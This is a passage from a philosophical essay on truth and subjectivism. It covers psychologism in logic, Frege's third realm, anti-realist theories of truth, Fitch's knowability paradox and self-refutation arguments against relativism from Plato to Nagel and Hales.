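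Premise 2 looks weaker now than it did in 1900. Logicians have built systems that allow some contradictions without allowing everything to follow from them, and philosophers disagree about which logic is correct, so it is harder to claim that the principle of non-contradiction is certain. But this doesn't make the principle psychological. A logician who rejects the principle thinks that some statement and its denial are both true, which is a different claim from saying that humans can believe contradictions.

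This difference is the subject of another of Husserl's arguments:

1. If the laws of logic were psychological laws, they would refer to psychological entities.
2. They do not refer to psychological entities.
3. So they are not psychological laws.

The law that a statement and its denial cannot both be true doesn't mention anyone's beliefs. Schlick answered that a logical proposition exists only in acts of judging. In his view, we can ignore what is peculiar to Anna's judgement or Ben's, but if we take away everything psychological, only the fact they are judging about is left. Jack Meiland gave Erdmann a better defence in 1976. He argued that the laws of logic could be true because of how minds work without mentioning minds, just as the laws of planetary motion are true because of gravity but don't mention it.

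Meiland's comparison shows that Husserl's argument is not conclusive, because what a law is about doesn't settle what makes it true. But it also commits the psychologistic logician to saying that a contradiction might be true if human minds were different, just as the planets would move differently if gravity were different. With different minds, people might well accept that it was both raining and not raining on the same street at the same moment, but nothing in psychology gives us a reason to believe that it might then really be both.

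Husserl aimed his argument from fallacies at Heymans in particular. If the laws of the syllogism described how people think, nobody could break them. But people commit fallacies, so the laws don't describe how people think.

Heymans replied that nobody who commits a fallacy breaks a law of thought, because the reasoner has already started from the wrong premises or misunderstood a term. On this view, Anna may have taken "if it is raining, the window is wet" to mean that the window is wet *only* if it is raining, and her conclusion does follow from that. Heymans said that anyone who thinks there are real exceptions must produce one.

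A counterexample would be difficult to produce, since we can nearly always find some misunderstanding that makes a bad inference look good. Constant, discussing a similar defence, objects that its supporters must then explain in purely psychological terms how understanding differs from misunderstanding. Evnine suggests an easier reply for them. Scientific laws often idealise, and a feather's slow fall doesn't refute a law of falling bodies that ignores the air. A psychological law of reasoning could likewise ignore tiredness and haste.

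But then someone has to decide which episodes of thinking show the law at work and which show interference. A physicist can measure air resistance separately. If most people reasoned about wet windows as Anna did, statistics alone would give us no reason to treat her inference as interference. We treat it as interference because its premises can be true when its conclusion is false. Husserl made the related point against Heymans that a psychological account of the syllogism can't explain why some inferences are valid and others invalid. Heymans's reply doesn't refute this point, although idealisation does defeat the original argument.

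### Truths and facts

Husserl thought that the law of gravity was true before Newton discovered it, and would have been true if nobody had ever thought of it. Christoph Sigwart, whom he was criticising, replied that Husserl had confused truths with facts. Sigwart held that only a judgement or statement can be true or false. The planets moved as the law describes long before Newton, but no true statement of the law existed until he formulated it, and it then became true of the past as well. Sigwart compared Husserl's mistake to the phrase "pretence of false facts" in the German criminal code, which calls facts false when only a report can be. Schlick agreed that facts are independent of us but truths are not.

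Russell, who opposed subjectivism, held much the same view. So Sigwart's reply is a good objection to the claim that truths exist eternally, but it does not support subjectivism. Suppose an astronomer in 1600 had formulated Newton's law. Her judgement would have been as true as Newton's, because it would have had the same content and the planets were already moving in the same way. Sigwart can say that there are no truths until somebody judges and still accept that whether a judgement is true depends on its content and on the facts.

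This works less well for mathematics and logic, because no object like a planet makes "two times two is four" true. Schlick held that the object of an abstract idea exists only in the idea itself. If so, the statement had nothing to be true of before people had the idea. Frege had mocked this kind of view in 1884, writing that on such a view astronomers would hesitate to calculate anything about the distant past, in case two times two had not yet evolved into four.

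### The third realm

Frege concludes that thoughts are neither things in the outer world nor ideas, and that "a third realm must be recognized". Thoughts can't be seen or touched, like ideas, but they exist without anyone having them, as things do. The Pythagorean theorem is timelessly true, and it was true before anyone discovered it, just as a planet was already affecting other planets before anyone saw it.

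The main problem with this view is that it makes it hard to understand how anyone thinks. Anna learns the theorem at a particular time, on a particular afternoon. Frege says that she grasps the thought without creating it, much as a hand grasps a pencil. But a hand and a pencil press on each other, and the astronomer's star sends her light, while a thing outside time can't do either. Burge, in *Frege on Knowing the Third Realm*, finds it puzzling that Frege set out to explain the nature of our knowledge of arithmetic and yet says very little about how we know its foundations. Schlick made a similar complaint about Husserl's independent truths. He asked how we would recognise one as true even if it entered a human mind by a miracle. Husserl's answer was self-evidence, though he had refused to let his opponents use it as a mark of truth.

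Evnine defends Frege against the charge that he cut logic off from thinkers altogether. He reads Frege as holding that nothing counts as thinking unless it conforms to logic at least to some extent. That may explain why thinkers are fairly logical, but it doesn't explain how Anna comes to grasp one theorem rather than another. Something about her must differ depending on which theorem she grasps, and once we can say what it is, we may no longer need a separate realm to explain what she is thinking.

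Dummett, who spent much of his career interpreting Frege, also came to doubt that the third realm is a realm of objects. In a reply quoted by Dejnožka (2022), he accepts that "senses—even thoughts—cannot be objects" and says that Frege should have held this view.

Even if we give up the third realm, Anna and Ben can still share a content, just as two people can be the same height without height existing as a separate thing. Schlick's talk of abstracting from individual acts of judging suggests a similar view. Anna and Ben disagree if her belief is true in exactly the circumstances in which his is false. The argument against private theorems requires nothing more. The distinction between truth and taking-to-be-true does not require a third realm either, since the water may boil at a different temperature from the one Anna and Ben both expect.

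Without the third realm, however, we need a replacement for Frege's account of what mathematical truths are about. We also need to know what makes two separate mental events have the same content, and whether Anna and Ben could both be thinking about water if neither had ever had contact with it.

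## Anti-realism: truth tied to evidence but not to opinion

Anti-realists can accept Frege's distinction between being true and being taken to be true. They tie truth to evidence, and a person's belief in something is usually not evidence for it. All the anti-realists discussed here agree that Anna was wrong about the rain, but they disagree about Socrates' sneeze, of which probably no trace remains.

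### Peirce and the end of inquiry

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American scientist and logician who founded pragmatism, thought that our whole conception of a thing consists in the practical effects we expect it to have. He applies this rule to reality in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878). He first defines the real as whatever has its characteristics "independent of what anybody may think them to be". He accepts this definition but wants a clearer one that tells us how true beliefs differ from false ones.

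Peirce finds it in the way scientists settle questions. One person measures the speed of light by studying the transits of Venus, another by the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others by the methods of Fizeau and Foucault. Their results may differ at first, but they move towards the same value as each person improves his method. Peirce concludes that truth is the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", and that reality is what that opinion represents.

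This seems to make reality depend on opinion, but Peirce replies that the final opinion does not depend on what you, I or any finite number of people think. Even if human perversity led everyone to accept an arbitrary claim for as long as the species lasts, that would not make it true, because a later species that investigated properly would reach a different opinion. So Peirce is further from subjectivism than Barnes and Bloor were in 1982, when they made truth depend on a community's consensus.

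Socrates' sneeze is a harder case for Peirce. He considers forgotten historical facts and says it is "unphilosophical" to suppose that any clear question would stay unanswered if people investigated for long enough. His example is the composition of the stars, which a few years earlier had seemed unknowable. But people could learn that from starlight, which was still arriving. If nothing that exists now depends on whether Socrates sneezed, another billion years of research won't settle the question. Peirce himself calls the convergence of opinion a "great hope", and for lost events it may be only a hope.

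Later in life he put the view differently. Atkins (2018), in *Peirce on Truth as the Predestinate Opinion*, reports that Peirce came to describe truth as what people would believe if they could work out the right method of inquiry. Philosophers now call a view "Peircean" if it makes a claim true exactly when people would believe it under ideal conditions for inquiry, whether or not anyone ever reaches those conditions. (In Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, Crispin Wright says he does not know whether Peirce ever unmistakably held this.)

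### Dummett on learning and showing what words mean

Michael Dummett reached anti-realism by thinking about language. He read Frege as a realist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)* explains that, for such a realist, every thought we can express is determinately true or false, even if we have no means of discovering which. On this view, understanding a sentence means knowing what would make it true. Dummett asked how anyone could know this about a sentence whose truth nobody could ever recognise.

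One of his arguments is about how people learn language. A child learns "it is raining" from people who say it when they can see rain and correct him when he says it at the wrong time. Nobody can teach him this way what it would mean for a sentence to be true if no one could ever tell that it was.

His other argument is about how people show what they know. Anna shows that she knows what "it is raining" means by looking outside and answering yes or no. If part of her understanding could never show in anything she did, other people could not know that they meant the same as she does. But what could she do to show that she knows what it is for Socrates to have sneezed without leaving a trace? Wright (1979), in *Strawson on Antirealism*, distinguishes what someone knows when they understand a sentence from the behaviour that shows they understand it. A realist can say that the person knows the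 sentence's truth condition, but still has to explain what behaviour could show this knowledge when no one may be able to verify the condition.

Dummett proposes instead that understanding a sentence consists in being able to recognise what would establish it, and this affects logic. Suppose we ask whether a hundred 7s in a row occur somewhere in the decimal expansion of pi. Finding the run or proving that there isn't one would settle the question, but we have no guarantee that we can do either. Intuitionists, who hold that a mathematical statement is true only if it can be proved, therefore refuse to assume that the run either occurs or does not. Dummett asked whether we should be equally cautious about other subjects, including the past. He declines to assert that the claim about the sneeze must be either true or false, but he does not say that it is neither.

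Bivalence is the principle that every statement is either true or false. Dummett often wrote as if accepting it made someone a realist, but Wright (1981), in *Dummett and Revisionism*, points out that realism requires a further step. Someone who accepts bivalence for the statement about the sneeze must admit that we cannot guarantee that truth always coincides with what can be decided. To conclude that some truth may really be impossible to verify, she must also infer "possibly this is not so" from "we cannot guarantee that this is so", and an intuitionist has reason to distrust that inference.

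A realist can reply that children don't learn sentences one at a time. Anna learned "sneezed", "in his sleep" and the past tense from cases that people could check, and she can combine them into a sentence that nobody can check. Wright compares checking a claim about the past to checking whether someone is standing behind me. Once I turn round to look, the words "behind me" no longer fit, but it would be absurd to say that I had failed to check the claim. In the same way, a jailer who was awake that night could have checked whether Socrates sneezed, although he would have used the present tense. Wright also notes that circumstances can prevent people from using an ability they have. Dummett might answer that recognising a sneeze as it happens is not the ability we need to explain. After thirty years of debate, Wright still found it hard to know what to think.

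*Dummettʼs Anti-Realism about Mathematical Statements* concludes that a realist can escape both arguments. The argument from acquisition does look weak once we allow that people learn words and combine them. The argument from manifestation is better, but it leaves realists with something to explain and doesn't prove that they cannot explain it.

### Putnam's idealised justification and his retreat

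Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, objected to what he called metaphysical realism, on which a scientific theory might pass every test we could ever apply and still be false. His argument that we could not all be brains in a vat was also directed against this view. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), which Wright quotes, Putnam proposed instead that "truth is an idealization of rational acceptability", meaning that a statement is true if it would be justified under ideal conditions for finding out. We can approach such conditions but never reach them, as with a frictionless surface.

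Truth is then independent of the justification anyone has here and now, though not of all justification. Anna's belief was justified when she looked at the wet window, but it would not have been under better conditions, so it was false. Sankey observes in *Putnam's Internal Realism in Retrospect* that Putnam can therefore keep the ordinary distinction between knowledge and justified belief.

In 1990 Putnam denied that he had ever imagined one set of conditions that was ideal for every question. To find out whether there is a chair in his study, a person should be in the study with the light on, with good eyesight and a clear head, and should look. Other questions need other conditions. Putnam's view then comes to something like this:

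P is true if and only if, were someone to judge P under good enough conditions, they would believe P.

Now let P be "Nobody is thinking about Putnam's study". Anyone who judges P is thinking about the study, so under good conditions they will see that P is false. By the definition, P is then never true, although there must be times when nobody is thinking about the study. Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. It arises because meeting the condition after "were" can change the very fact in question. Wright repairs the principle by moving that condition to the front:

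Were someone to judge P under good enough conditions, P would be true if and only if they believed P.

This implies nothing about whether P is true while nobody is judging it. As in Wright's test for colours, "good enough" has to mean more than "whatever it takes"; otherwise even the most extreme realist could accept the principle.

By 1994 Putnam had given up tying truth to justification in this way. His example was Lizzie Borden, whom a jury acquitted in 1893 of killing her father and stepmother with an axe. He now said that it may be true that she killed them even if we can never establish it, and that it would be true simply because she did. This means only that some killings cannot be recognised as killings, which is hardly mysterious.

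Wright thinks Putnam did not need to concede so much. A witness in the Borden house would have been well placed to judge, and the repaired principle does not require that we can be in that position now. A harder case is Putnam's conjecture that there are no intelligent extraterrestrials. Nobody could establish this by searching the whole universe, but Wright suggests that a good enough theory of how intelligent life arises might justify the conjecture. Wright can accept that the theory might be out of reach only because the data are too far away. But if Putnam meant that even the best possible theory might turn out false through bad luck, Wright asks what Putnam still objects to in metaphysical realism.

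### Superassertibility

Wright has also proposed superassertibility, a notion of truth for anti-realists that needs no ideal conditions. Roughly, as Edwards (1996) explains in *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility*, a statement is superassertible if some available state of information warrants it and every achievable enlargement of that information does too. The water on the window warranted Anna's belief that it was raining, but opening the door added information that removed the warrant. So her belief was never superassertible, however sure she felt. Being convinced that Socrates sneezed does not make it superassertible that he did, because the conviction adds no information about Socrates.

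Wright allows that truth may be superassertibility in some subjects and a different property in others. *Minimalism, Deflationism, Pragmatism, Pluralism* (Wright 2001) begins with a list of platitudes, for example that a true proposition accurately reflects how matters stand, that a proposition may be true without being justified, and that whatever is once true is always true. Any property that satisfies the platitudes in a given subject can serve as truth there. An anti-realist about comedy could then be right even if a realist about stars is also right.

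Edwards objects that many of our tests may fail to give the right result even under ideal conditions. A coin slightly biased towards heads might, by chance, land heads and tails about equally often in every series of tosses that anyone could carry out. All the evidence anyone could get would then support the false claim that the coin is fair. Smith raises a different difficulty in *Superassertibility and the equivalence schema*. Superassertibility can be a kind of truth only if "it is superassertible that P" holds exactly when P does, and Smith argues that Wright's proof of this needs a premise that Wright has not properly motivated.

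### Fitch's paradox

Many anti-realists say that every truth can be known. In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a short proof which implies that if every truth can be known, every truth is in fact known. He had received the argument in 1945 from an anonymous referee, later identified as Alonzo Church. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) sets out the proof, which needs very little logic.

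Let K*p* mean that someone at some time knows that *p*. Let *p* be the claim that rain fell at noon on 3 May 1204 on the spot where Anna's house now stands. Suppose that it did, and that nobody ever knows it. The proof first shows that nobody could know this combination of facts:

1. Suppose someone knows that (*p* and not-K*p*).
2. Whoever knows two things together knows each of them. So K*p*, and also K(not-K*p*).
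3. Only what is true can be known. So from K(not-K*p*) we get not-K*p*.
4. Now we have both K*p* and not-K*p*, a contradiction. So nobody knows that (*p* and not-K*p*).
5. This was proved from logic and the meaning of "know" alone, so it holds necessarily. It is impossible for anyone to know that (*p* and not-K*p*).

The second part brings in the anti-realist's principle:

6. Suppose that *p* is true and nobody ever knows it: (*p* and not-K*p*).
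7. If every truth can be known, it is possible for someone to know that (*p* and not-K*p*).
8. Line 7 contradicts line 5. So line 6 is false: not-(*p* and not-K*p*).
9. So if *p*, then K*p*. Nothing in the proof depended on which claim *p* was, so every truth is known by someone at some time.

If line 9 were right, no rain could ever have fallen without somebody knowing about it at some time. Holding a belief still would not make it true. But an anti-realist who only wanted to say that every truth can be known would have to say that every truth is known by someone at some time. Replacing knowledge with rational belief does not help much, since a similar proof works there too.

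Neil Tennant replies by restricting the principle. He calls a claim "Cartesian" if no contradiction follows from supposing that someone knows it, and says only that every *Cartesian* truth can be known. Line 5 shows that (*p* and not-K*p*) is not Cartesian, so line 7 no longer follows.

Critics complain that Tennant's only reason for the restriction is that it avoids the paradox. He answers that the restriction leaves the real dispute untouched. Realists think some truths are unknowable because of their subject, such as a lost event in the past, whereas Fitch's claim is unknowable only because of its logical form. This answer is fair, since a realist who wants to show that the truth about Socrates may be unknowable needs more than Fitch's proof.

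Timothy Williamson, however, tried to bring the paradox back without breaking Tennant's rule. Suppose there is a piece of Roman pottery at a certain spot and nobody ever knows it. Let *n* be the number of books actually on Williamson's desk. Then the claim "There is pottery at that spot, and if anyone ever knows that there is, *n* is even" is true, because in standard logic an "if" statement is true when its first part is false. If the claim can be known, there is a possible situation in which someone knows it. That person also knows about the pottery, so in that situation *n* is even. An odd number, such as 13, could not have been even, so *n* is in fact even. The same argument with "odd" in place of "even" shows that *n* is odd.

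Tennant replied that one of the two claims always breaks his rule. If *n* is 13, then supposing that someone knows the "even" claim implies that 13 is even, which is a contradiction. They were still arguing about this in 2010. Tennant's reply works if facts about which numbers are even count as logic, but it makes it harder to tell which claims his principle covers, because we have to count the books before we can know whether the "even" claim is Cartesian.

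Williamson had suggested another way out in 1982: accept the proof up to line 8 and reject line 9. In intuitionistic logic, showing that a claim's denial is impossible does not establish the claim. So line 8 yields only that if *p* is true, then it is *not the case that nobody ever knows* it. An intuitionist can consistently accept both that no truth is unknown and that not all truths are known, although the two claims sound contradictory. Dummett later welcomed the weaker conclusion as the best statement of his own view.

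The problems are easiest to see with an example, such as whether Socrates sneezed. Even for an intuitionist, line 8 also implies that if nobody ever knows that *p*, then not-*p*. So if nobody ever knows that Socrates sneezed, he did not sneeze. Likewise, if nobody ever knows that he did *not* sneeze, then it is not the case that he did not. The ordinary assumption that nobody will ever know either way therefore leads to a contradiction. The intuitionist has to reject that assumption, and can say only that not every question gets an answer. This may be tolerable in mathematics, where truth and proof are arguably close, but it is much less plausible for sneezes, because if nobody finds out that something happened, that is no reason to think it did not.

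Wright's repaired principle avoids the proof without changing the logic. The claim "rain fell here, and nobody ever rationally believes that it did" shows how. Anyone well placed to judge this claim would either find that no rain fell or come to believe that it did. Either way, the whole claim would be false and they would not believe it, as the principle requires. But the claim can be true as long as nobody judges it in those conditions. Wright therefore accepts some truths that nobody could recognise, and is no longer an anti-realist in the narrow sense.

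### Rorty and the agreement of one's peers

Peirce and Putnam both idealised the inquirers whose agreement counts, but the American philosopher Richard Rorty thought we could do without the idealisation. In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), he treated justification as acceptance by a community and suggested that truth might be little more than what our peers will let us get away with saying.

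His reasons were mostly practical. Someone who wants true beliefs can only check whether her beliefs are justified, and there is no second task of checking whether they are also true. Pragmatists should drop a goal that makes no difference to what anyone does. The end of inquiry is no better as a goal, since nobody could tell that they had reached it. We also can't step outside all our beliefs and compare them with the world. We can only justify them to other people, and different people ask for different reasons.

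The obvious objection is that a whole community can be justified and still be wrong. Ancient astronomers had a good argument that the Earth stands still. If it moved round the Sun, the stars should seem to shift slightly over the year, and nobody could see any shift. The stars do shift, but too little to see without a telescope. The astronomers' peers were therefore justified in letting them say that the Earth was at rest, even though it was moving.

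Rorty could say that we call the astronomers wrong because we can now justify a different belief to *our* peers. He kept a cautionary use of "true" for this purpose. When we say that a belief is justified but perhaps not true, we warn that a better-informed audience might reject it. But an audience isn't better informed just because it is later or larger. If everyone forgot about telescopes and went back to the old view, Rorty would presumably not want to say that the Earth had stopped moving.

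Equating truth with acceptance also creates a logical problem. It should be true that Socrates did not sneeze exactly when it is not true that he did. But we are in what Wright calls a neutral state of information, with no warrant for either claim, and our peers won't let us assert either one. If "true" meant "acceptable to our peers", their refusal to accept that he sneezed would make it acceptable to say that he didn't, which it isn't. Rorty later held that nobody should try to say what truth consists in, which avoids this argument and brings him close to deflationism.

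### If "true" adds nothing

Deflationists hold that philosophers can say nothing important about truth beyond what follows from a schema such as this:

It is true that P if and only if P.

According to deflationists, someone who says it is true that it is raining is saying only that it is raining. The word "true" is still useful for endorsing claims one cannot repeat, as in "everything the witness said is true". But deflationists think truth has no hidden nature, and they conclude that the old disputes about what truth is have no real subject.

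Wright accepts the schema but denies that this follows from it. The case of Socrates shows that being true differs from being warranted, even though any evidence that warrants asserting P also warrants asserting that P is true. People who make assertions therefore aim at something besides warrant, and Wright thinks a deflationist has to explain what it is. The deflationist will answer that the claim that there is no life on Mars meets this further standard if and only if there is no life on Mars. Wright replies that she is assuming we already know how that claim differs from the claim that we have good evidence for it, and that anyone who knows this already grasps a standard of truth. The deflationist could insist that the difference is only between a fact about Mars and a fact about our evidence, and that explaining it requires no property of truth, which seems to leave this point undecided.

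The deflationist's schema doesn't help a subjectivist, because Anna's beliefs don't appear on its right-hand side. It is true that it is raining if it is raining, and the hose made her believe it was raining when it wasn't. The schema also doesn't settle the dispute between realists and anti-realists, because they can continue it without the word "true". They can ask whether Socrates either sneezed or didn't, when nobody could find out which, and what in our use of the word "sneezed" gives that question a meaning.

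## Whether subjectivism about thought refutes itself

If subjectivism about thought is true whatever anyone thinks, it is an exception to itself, but if it is true only for the subjectivist, other people may wonder why it should concern them. Philosophers have argued since Plato about whether this defeats subjectivism, and much of the argument is about what it means for a view to be true "for" someone.

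### Plato's argument against Protagoras

In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates first gets Protagoras's doctrine stated exactly. He and the mathematician Theodorus, a friend of Protagoras, agree that whatever appears to a person "really is to him to whom it appears". The argument then goes:

1. Everyone believes that some people know more than others. In a storm or an illness they look for someone who knows what to do, and they think that ignorant people have false opinions.
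2. If they are right, some opinions are false. If they are wrong, their own opinion is a false one. Either way, not all opinions are true.
3. When Theodorus reaches an opinion, it is true for him. But countless people think it is false, so it is false for them.
4. Protagoras believes his doctrine and most people don't. So it is more false than true, by as much as the unbelievers outnumber the believers.
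5. Protagoras grants that everyone's opinions are true. So he grants the truth of his opponents' opinion that his doctrine is false.
6. So he concedes that his doctrine is false.
7. His opponents don't concede that they are wrong, and he has to grant that they are right about this too.
8. So everyone disputes the doctrine, including Protagoras, and it is true for nobody, "neither to anyone else nor to him".

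Socrates uses the qualifier "for him" or "for them" in steps 3 and 8. In step 4 he replaces it with a count of how many people hold each view, and in steps 2, 5, 6 and 7 he leaves it out. *Relativism and Self-Refutation in the Theaetetus* (Erginel 2009) shows how much this matters by setting out the central steps with and without the qualifier. Without it, every judgement is true, someone judges that claim to be false, and the claim is therefore false. This argument is valid, and the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus took it to be Plato's. With the qualifier, whatever anyone judges is true for that person, someone judges that claim to be false, and the claim is therefore false for that person. Protagoras can accept this conclusion as easily as he accepted that the wind is cold for one person and not for another.

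Gregory Vlastos thought that Plato had dropped the qualifier by accident. That is hard to believe, since Socrates had stated the doctrine with the qualifier only a page earlier. Gail Fine suggests instead that Protagoras never needed the qualifier, because he held that all beliefs are simply true. On this reading the argument works, but Erginel objects that any disagreement about something other than perception would then refute Protagoras at once, and Plato would have had no reason to take such trouble over him.

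Myles Burnyeat's *Protagoras and the self-refutation in Plato's Theaetetus* (1976) defends the argument with qualifiers such as "for Socrates" left in. He thinks it would be "perverse dishonesty" for Plato to win by omitting them. On his reading, "true for Socrates" means true in Socrates' private world. Suppose Socrates believes that the measure doctrine is false and that his own beliefs, like everyone's, can be mistaken. Then believing something is not enough to make it true in Socrates' world. But Protagoras said that believing is enough in *everyone's* world. Chappell's *Reading the περιτροπή* quotes a companion paper in which Burnyeat writes that Protagoras claims that everyone lives in a relativistic world and is "forced by that very claim to admit that no one does".

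This is a much better argument than the one Sextus found, but Protagoras can still answer it. He can say that whatever Socrates believes is so for Socrates, and that it is so for Socrates that his beliefs don't make things so. These claims contradict each other only if Socrates' world must be as it is *according to* Socrates' world. Protagoras could deny this by adding another qualifier, and could add more each time someone objected. He would avoid contradiction, but it would become hard to say what he was telling anyone.

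Burnyeat also argues that to assert a doctrine is to put it forward as true, not merely as true for the speaker, and that no number of qualifiers can remove that commitment. On this view, Protagoras made that commitment when he wrote a book called *Truth* and expected people to read it. Erginel similarly concludes that relativism about truth either refutes itself or violates the conditions of rational discussion in some other way.

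Westacott (2000), in *Relativism, Truth and Implicit Commitments*, defends relativists against this kind of charge. He argues that an action commits someone to a belief only if the action would make no sense without that belief. A relativist can have many reasons for arguing. For example, Protagoras, who compared teachers to doctors, could write a book to improve his readers without supposing that it was true for them before they read it.

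But a doctor also makes predictions. A sick man may take a drug because he believes that his food will taste pleasant tomorrow, and then find that the food tastes bitter. By his own later judgement, which Protagoras says is the measure, his prediction was wrong. Socrates makes this point about the future later in the dialogue, and it is a stronger objection to Protagoras than the charge of self-refutation because it relies only on the patient's own standards.

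Plato seems to have known that Protagoras would not have given in. Socrates imagines him emerging from the ground up to his neck, proving that both speakers are talking nonsense, and then running off. Socrates then suggests that the doctrine might be safest if it no longer covered all thought but only things like hot, dry and sweet, and if Protagoras allowed that some people know more than others about health.

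### Husserl's version and Natorp's complaint

Husserl used a self-refutation argument against the psychological logicians. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he tried to show that every form of psychologism makes truth relative to the human species, and that all relativism is absurd. He began with individual relativism, arguing that the same sentence cannot be both true and false, and that relativism cannot itself be only relatively true. He admitted that nobody could argue a real Protagorean out of this position, but thought that "normally disposed" people could see its error.

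He thought relativism about species was harder to refute. One reason he rejected it was that the principle of non-contradiction is part of the meaning of "true", so one thought cannot be true for humans and false for another species. Another was that the world corresponds to the whole system of truths about it, so if truth were relative to species, there would be no single system of truths and therefore no single world.

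The philosopher Paul Natorp reviewed Husserl's book in 1901 and suspected that it assumed what it was meant to prove. Husserl had written that individual relativism is refuted as soon as someone states it. Natorp answered that this holds only for people who already understand that logic is objective, and "this is precisely what the skeptic denies". A sceptic might also say that he would like strictly valid theories but feels they are an impossible ideal.

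Natorp's complaint is fair against Husserl's argument from the meaning of "true". A relativist who says "true for humans" is proposing to replace the ordinary word, so Husserl can't refute the proposal by pointing out what that word means. A relativist also won't be troubled to hear that there is no single world, since Protagoras believed something close to that. But Natorp's sceptic has only a feeling about what is possible, whereas Benno Erdmann had a theory.

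Husserl's argument against Erdmann in particular doesn't beg the question in the same way. Erdmann held both that humans cannot imagine any alternative to the laws of logic and that these are psychological laws. But people can always imagine alternatives to a psychological law. Anna can imagine creatures who remember faces better than humans do, or who never grow tired. If she can't imagine an alternative to the principle of non-contradiction, that is some reason to think the principle is not a psychological law. Erdmann could answer that a few psychological laws are exceptions because they also govern imagination. He would then need other evidence that these laws are psychological, since his opponents also expect people to be unable to imagine alternatives to them.

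Husserl also argued that if truth came from the human constitution, a world without humans would contain no truth. He considered this absurd because it would then be *true* that there was no truth. Christoph Sigwart's distinction between truths and facts resolves this objection. From our world, we can truly describe a world without judgements, just as we can describe a silent room without making it noisy.

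### Nagel's dilemma

Thomas Nagel revived the argument in *The Last Word* (1997), which argues against the suspicion that all reasoning only expresses who the reasoner is. He asks whether the claim that everything is subjective is itself objective or subjective. If it is objective, it is false, because at least one claim is objective. If it is subjective, it gives nobody a reason to accept it, since it doesn't rule out any objective claim, including the claim that it is objectively false. In a passage that *Thomas Nagel on Truth and Relativism* reproduces, he writes that many forms of subjectivism reduce to either self-contradiction or "vacuity", with the vacuous forms amounting only to the claim that we believe whatever we believe.

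A. W. Moore calls this objection facile in *One or Two Dogmas of Objectivism*, and thinks its second half is confused. Even if subjectivism is itself subjective, he argues, there can still be a reason to accept it, "if only subjective reason". If there are no objective claims, it only needs to rule out other subjective claims, and it does rule out the claim, made from the same point of view, that some beliefs are objective.

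For example, Anna believes that today is Friday. She believes this from the point of view of a particular day, but she has a good reason for it, because she bought Friday's newspaper this morning. Her belief also conflicts with her husband's belief, on the same day, that today is Thursday. She can't choose what day it is. Moore suggests that we may have as little control over the point of view from which all beliefs appear subjective, at least while we are thinking about these questions.

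Nagel might ask whether some beliefs are objective from other points of view. Moore replies that a subjectivist can say there are no such points of view. Perhaps only people who share our point of view have the concepts "objective" and "subjective", so nobody outside it could disagree.

Moore's reply succeeds, but it doesn't defend Ben. If today is Thursday, Anna is wrong however convinced she is, so her belief is not subjective in Ben's sense. Ben can't use Anna's newspaper as an example of a subjective reason, because the newspaper is a good reason only if it bears on what day it is, not merely on what Anna thinks.

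### Using reason to criticise reason

Nagel has a deeper argument that doesn't depend on the dilemma. "We cannot criticize some of our own claims of reason without employing reason", he writes. Someone who says that logic is only a habit of Western minds has to give evidence, draw conclusions from it and avoid contradicting himself, and in doing so he relies on logic. A person can look at many of her beliefs from outside and explain them by her upbringing, but Nagel thinks she will eventually reach some thoughts she has to use in giving the explanation, and that she cannot judge these from outside.

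Moore asks what this shows. Nagel argues that we can't consider whether our belief that *p* is objective without assuming *p*, which is different from assuming that the belief is *objective*. Nagel therefore has to show both that considering the belief's status forces us to use the belief and that using it commits us to its objectivity.

Moore doubts that Nagel has established the first for individual beliefs. His example is *modus tollens*, the rule behind this inference: if it is raining, the street is wet; the street is not wet; so it is not raining. Someone asking whether her belief in this rule is objective could avoid "if" thoughts while she considers it. She may find the rule impossible to doubt, but she doesn't have to rely on it.

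Nagel would answer that he is mainly concerned with whole ways of thinking, and that nobody can consider anything without using *some* logic. Moore says that everything then depends on how broadly we understand a "way of thinking":

- If it is narrow, people may be able to do without it. A logician who accepts that every statement is either true or false could discuss the status of that principle using a logic that lacks it.
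- If it is broad enough to be unavoidable, it may include very different kinds of reasoning with no concepts in common. We always have to use one of them, but it doesn't follow that any of them is objective.

Nagel argues that a person can challenge tea-leaf reading without reading tea leaves, but can't challenge reasoning without reasoning. Moore thinks the comparison is unfair, because tea-leaf reading is itself a poor piece of reasoning. The proper comparison would be with some better piece of reasoning, and people can challenge many of those without relying on them either.

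The second gap seems to me harder to close, but there is no need to overstate it.

Nagel insists that certain beliefs dominate anything we might say about them, and that we have no choice but to think them "straight". Moore reads this as an argument that the beliefs are *true*. Whether they are also free of any point of view is a further question, which takes hard work to answer. Moore worries that people could use the same method to defend prejudices they can't imagine giving up. Nagel could have reduced this worry by showing that the method fails where it should, for example with beliefs about humour or colour.

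Simon Blackburn's *Review of Thomas Nagel, The Last Word* makes a similar criticism. Suppose a scientist says that a drug trial is more reliable when neither doctors nor patients know who received the drug, and a relativist replies, "That's just us." If the relativist means that some other method is better, the scientist wins, because there is no better method. But winning this argument about drug trials doesn't show that an order of reasons exists independently of human minds, as Nagel also wants to claim. Going from "*p*" to "it is true that *p*" to "it is really a fact that *p*" adds nothing new. Blackburn compares these steps to a ladder lying flat on the ground, and accuses Nagel of using its "horizontal nature" to climb it.

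These criticisms don't help Ben much. Even if Nagel has shown only that some beliefs are undeniably true, he has still shown that Ben can't argue for subjectivism without treating some claims as correct and some inferences as good. Moore and Blackburn deny that this establishes a broader theory of what makes those claims correct and those inferences good.

### Stating relativism consistently

In 1997, Steven Hales tried to find exactly where relativism contradicts itself and how to repair it. Kölbel (1999), in *Saving Relativism from Its Saviour*, explains that Hales treated relativism as a kind of modality, like possibility and necessity. A claim is possible if it is true in some possible world, and necessary if it is true in all of them. Likewise, a claim is relatively true if it is true from some perspective, and absolutely true if it is true from every perspective.

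Let S be the strong thesis that every claim is true from some perspectives and untrue from others. The charge of self-refutation then looks like this:

1. If S is true from every perspective, it is an exception to itself, so S is false.
2. If S is untrue from some perspective, then from that perspective there is a claim that doesn't vary between perspectives.
3. If a claim doesn't vary according to one perspective, it doesn't vary.
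4. So in either case some claim doesn't vary, and S is false.

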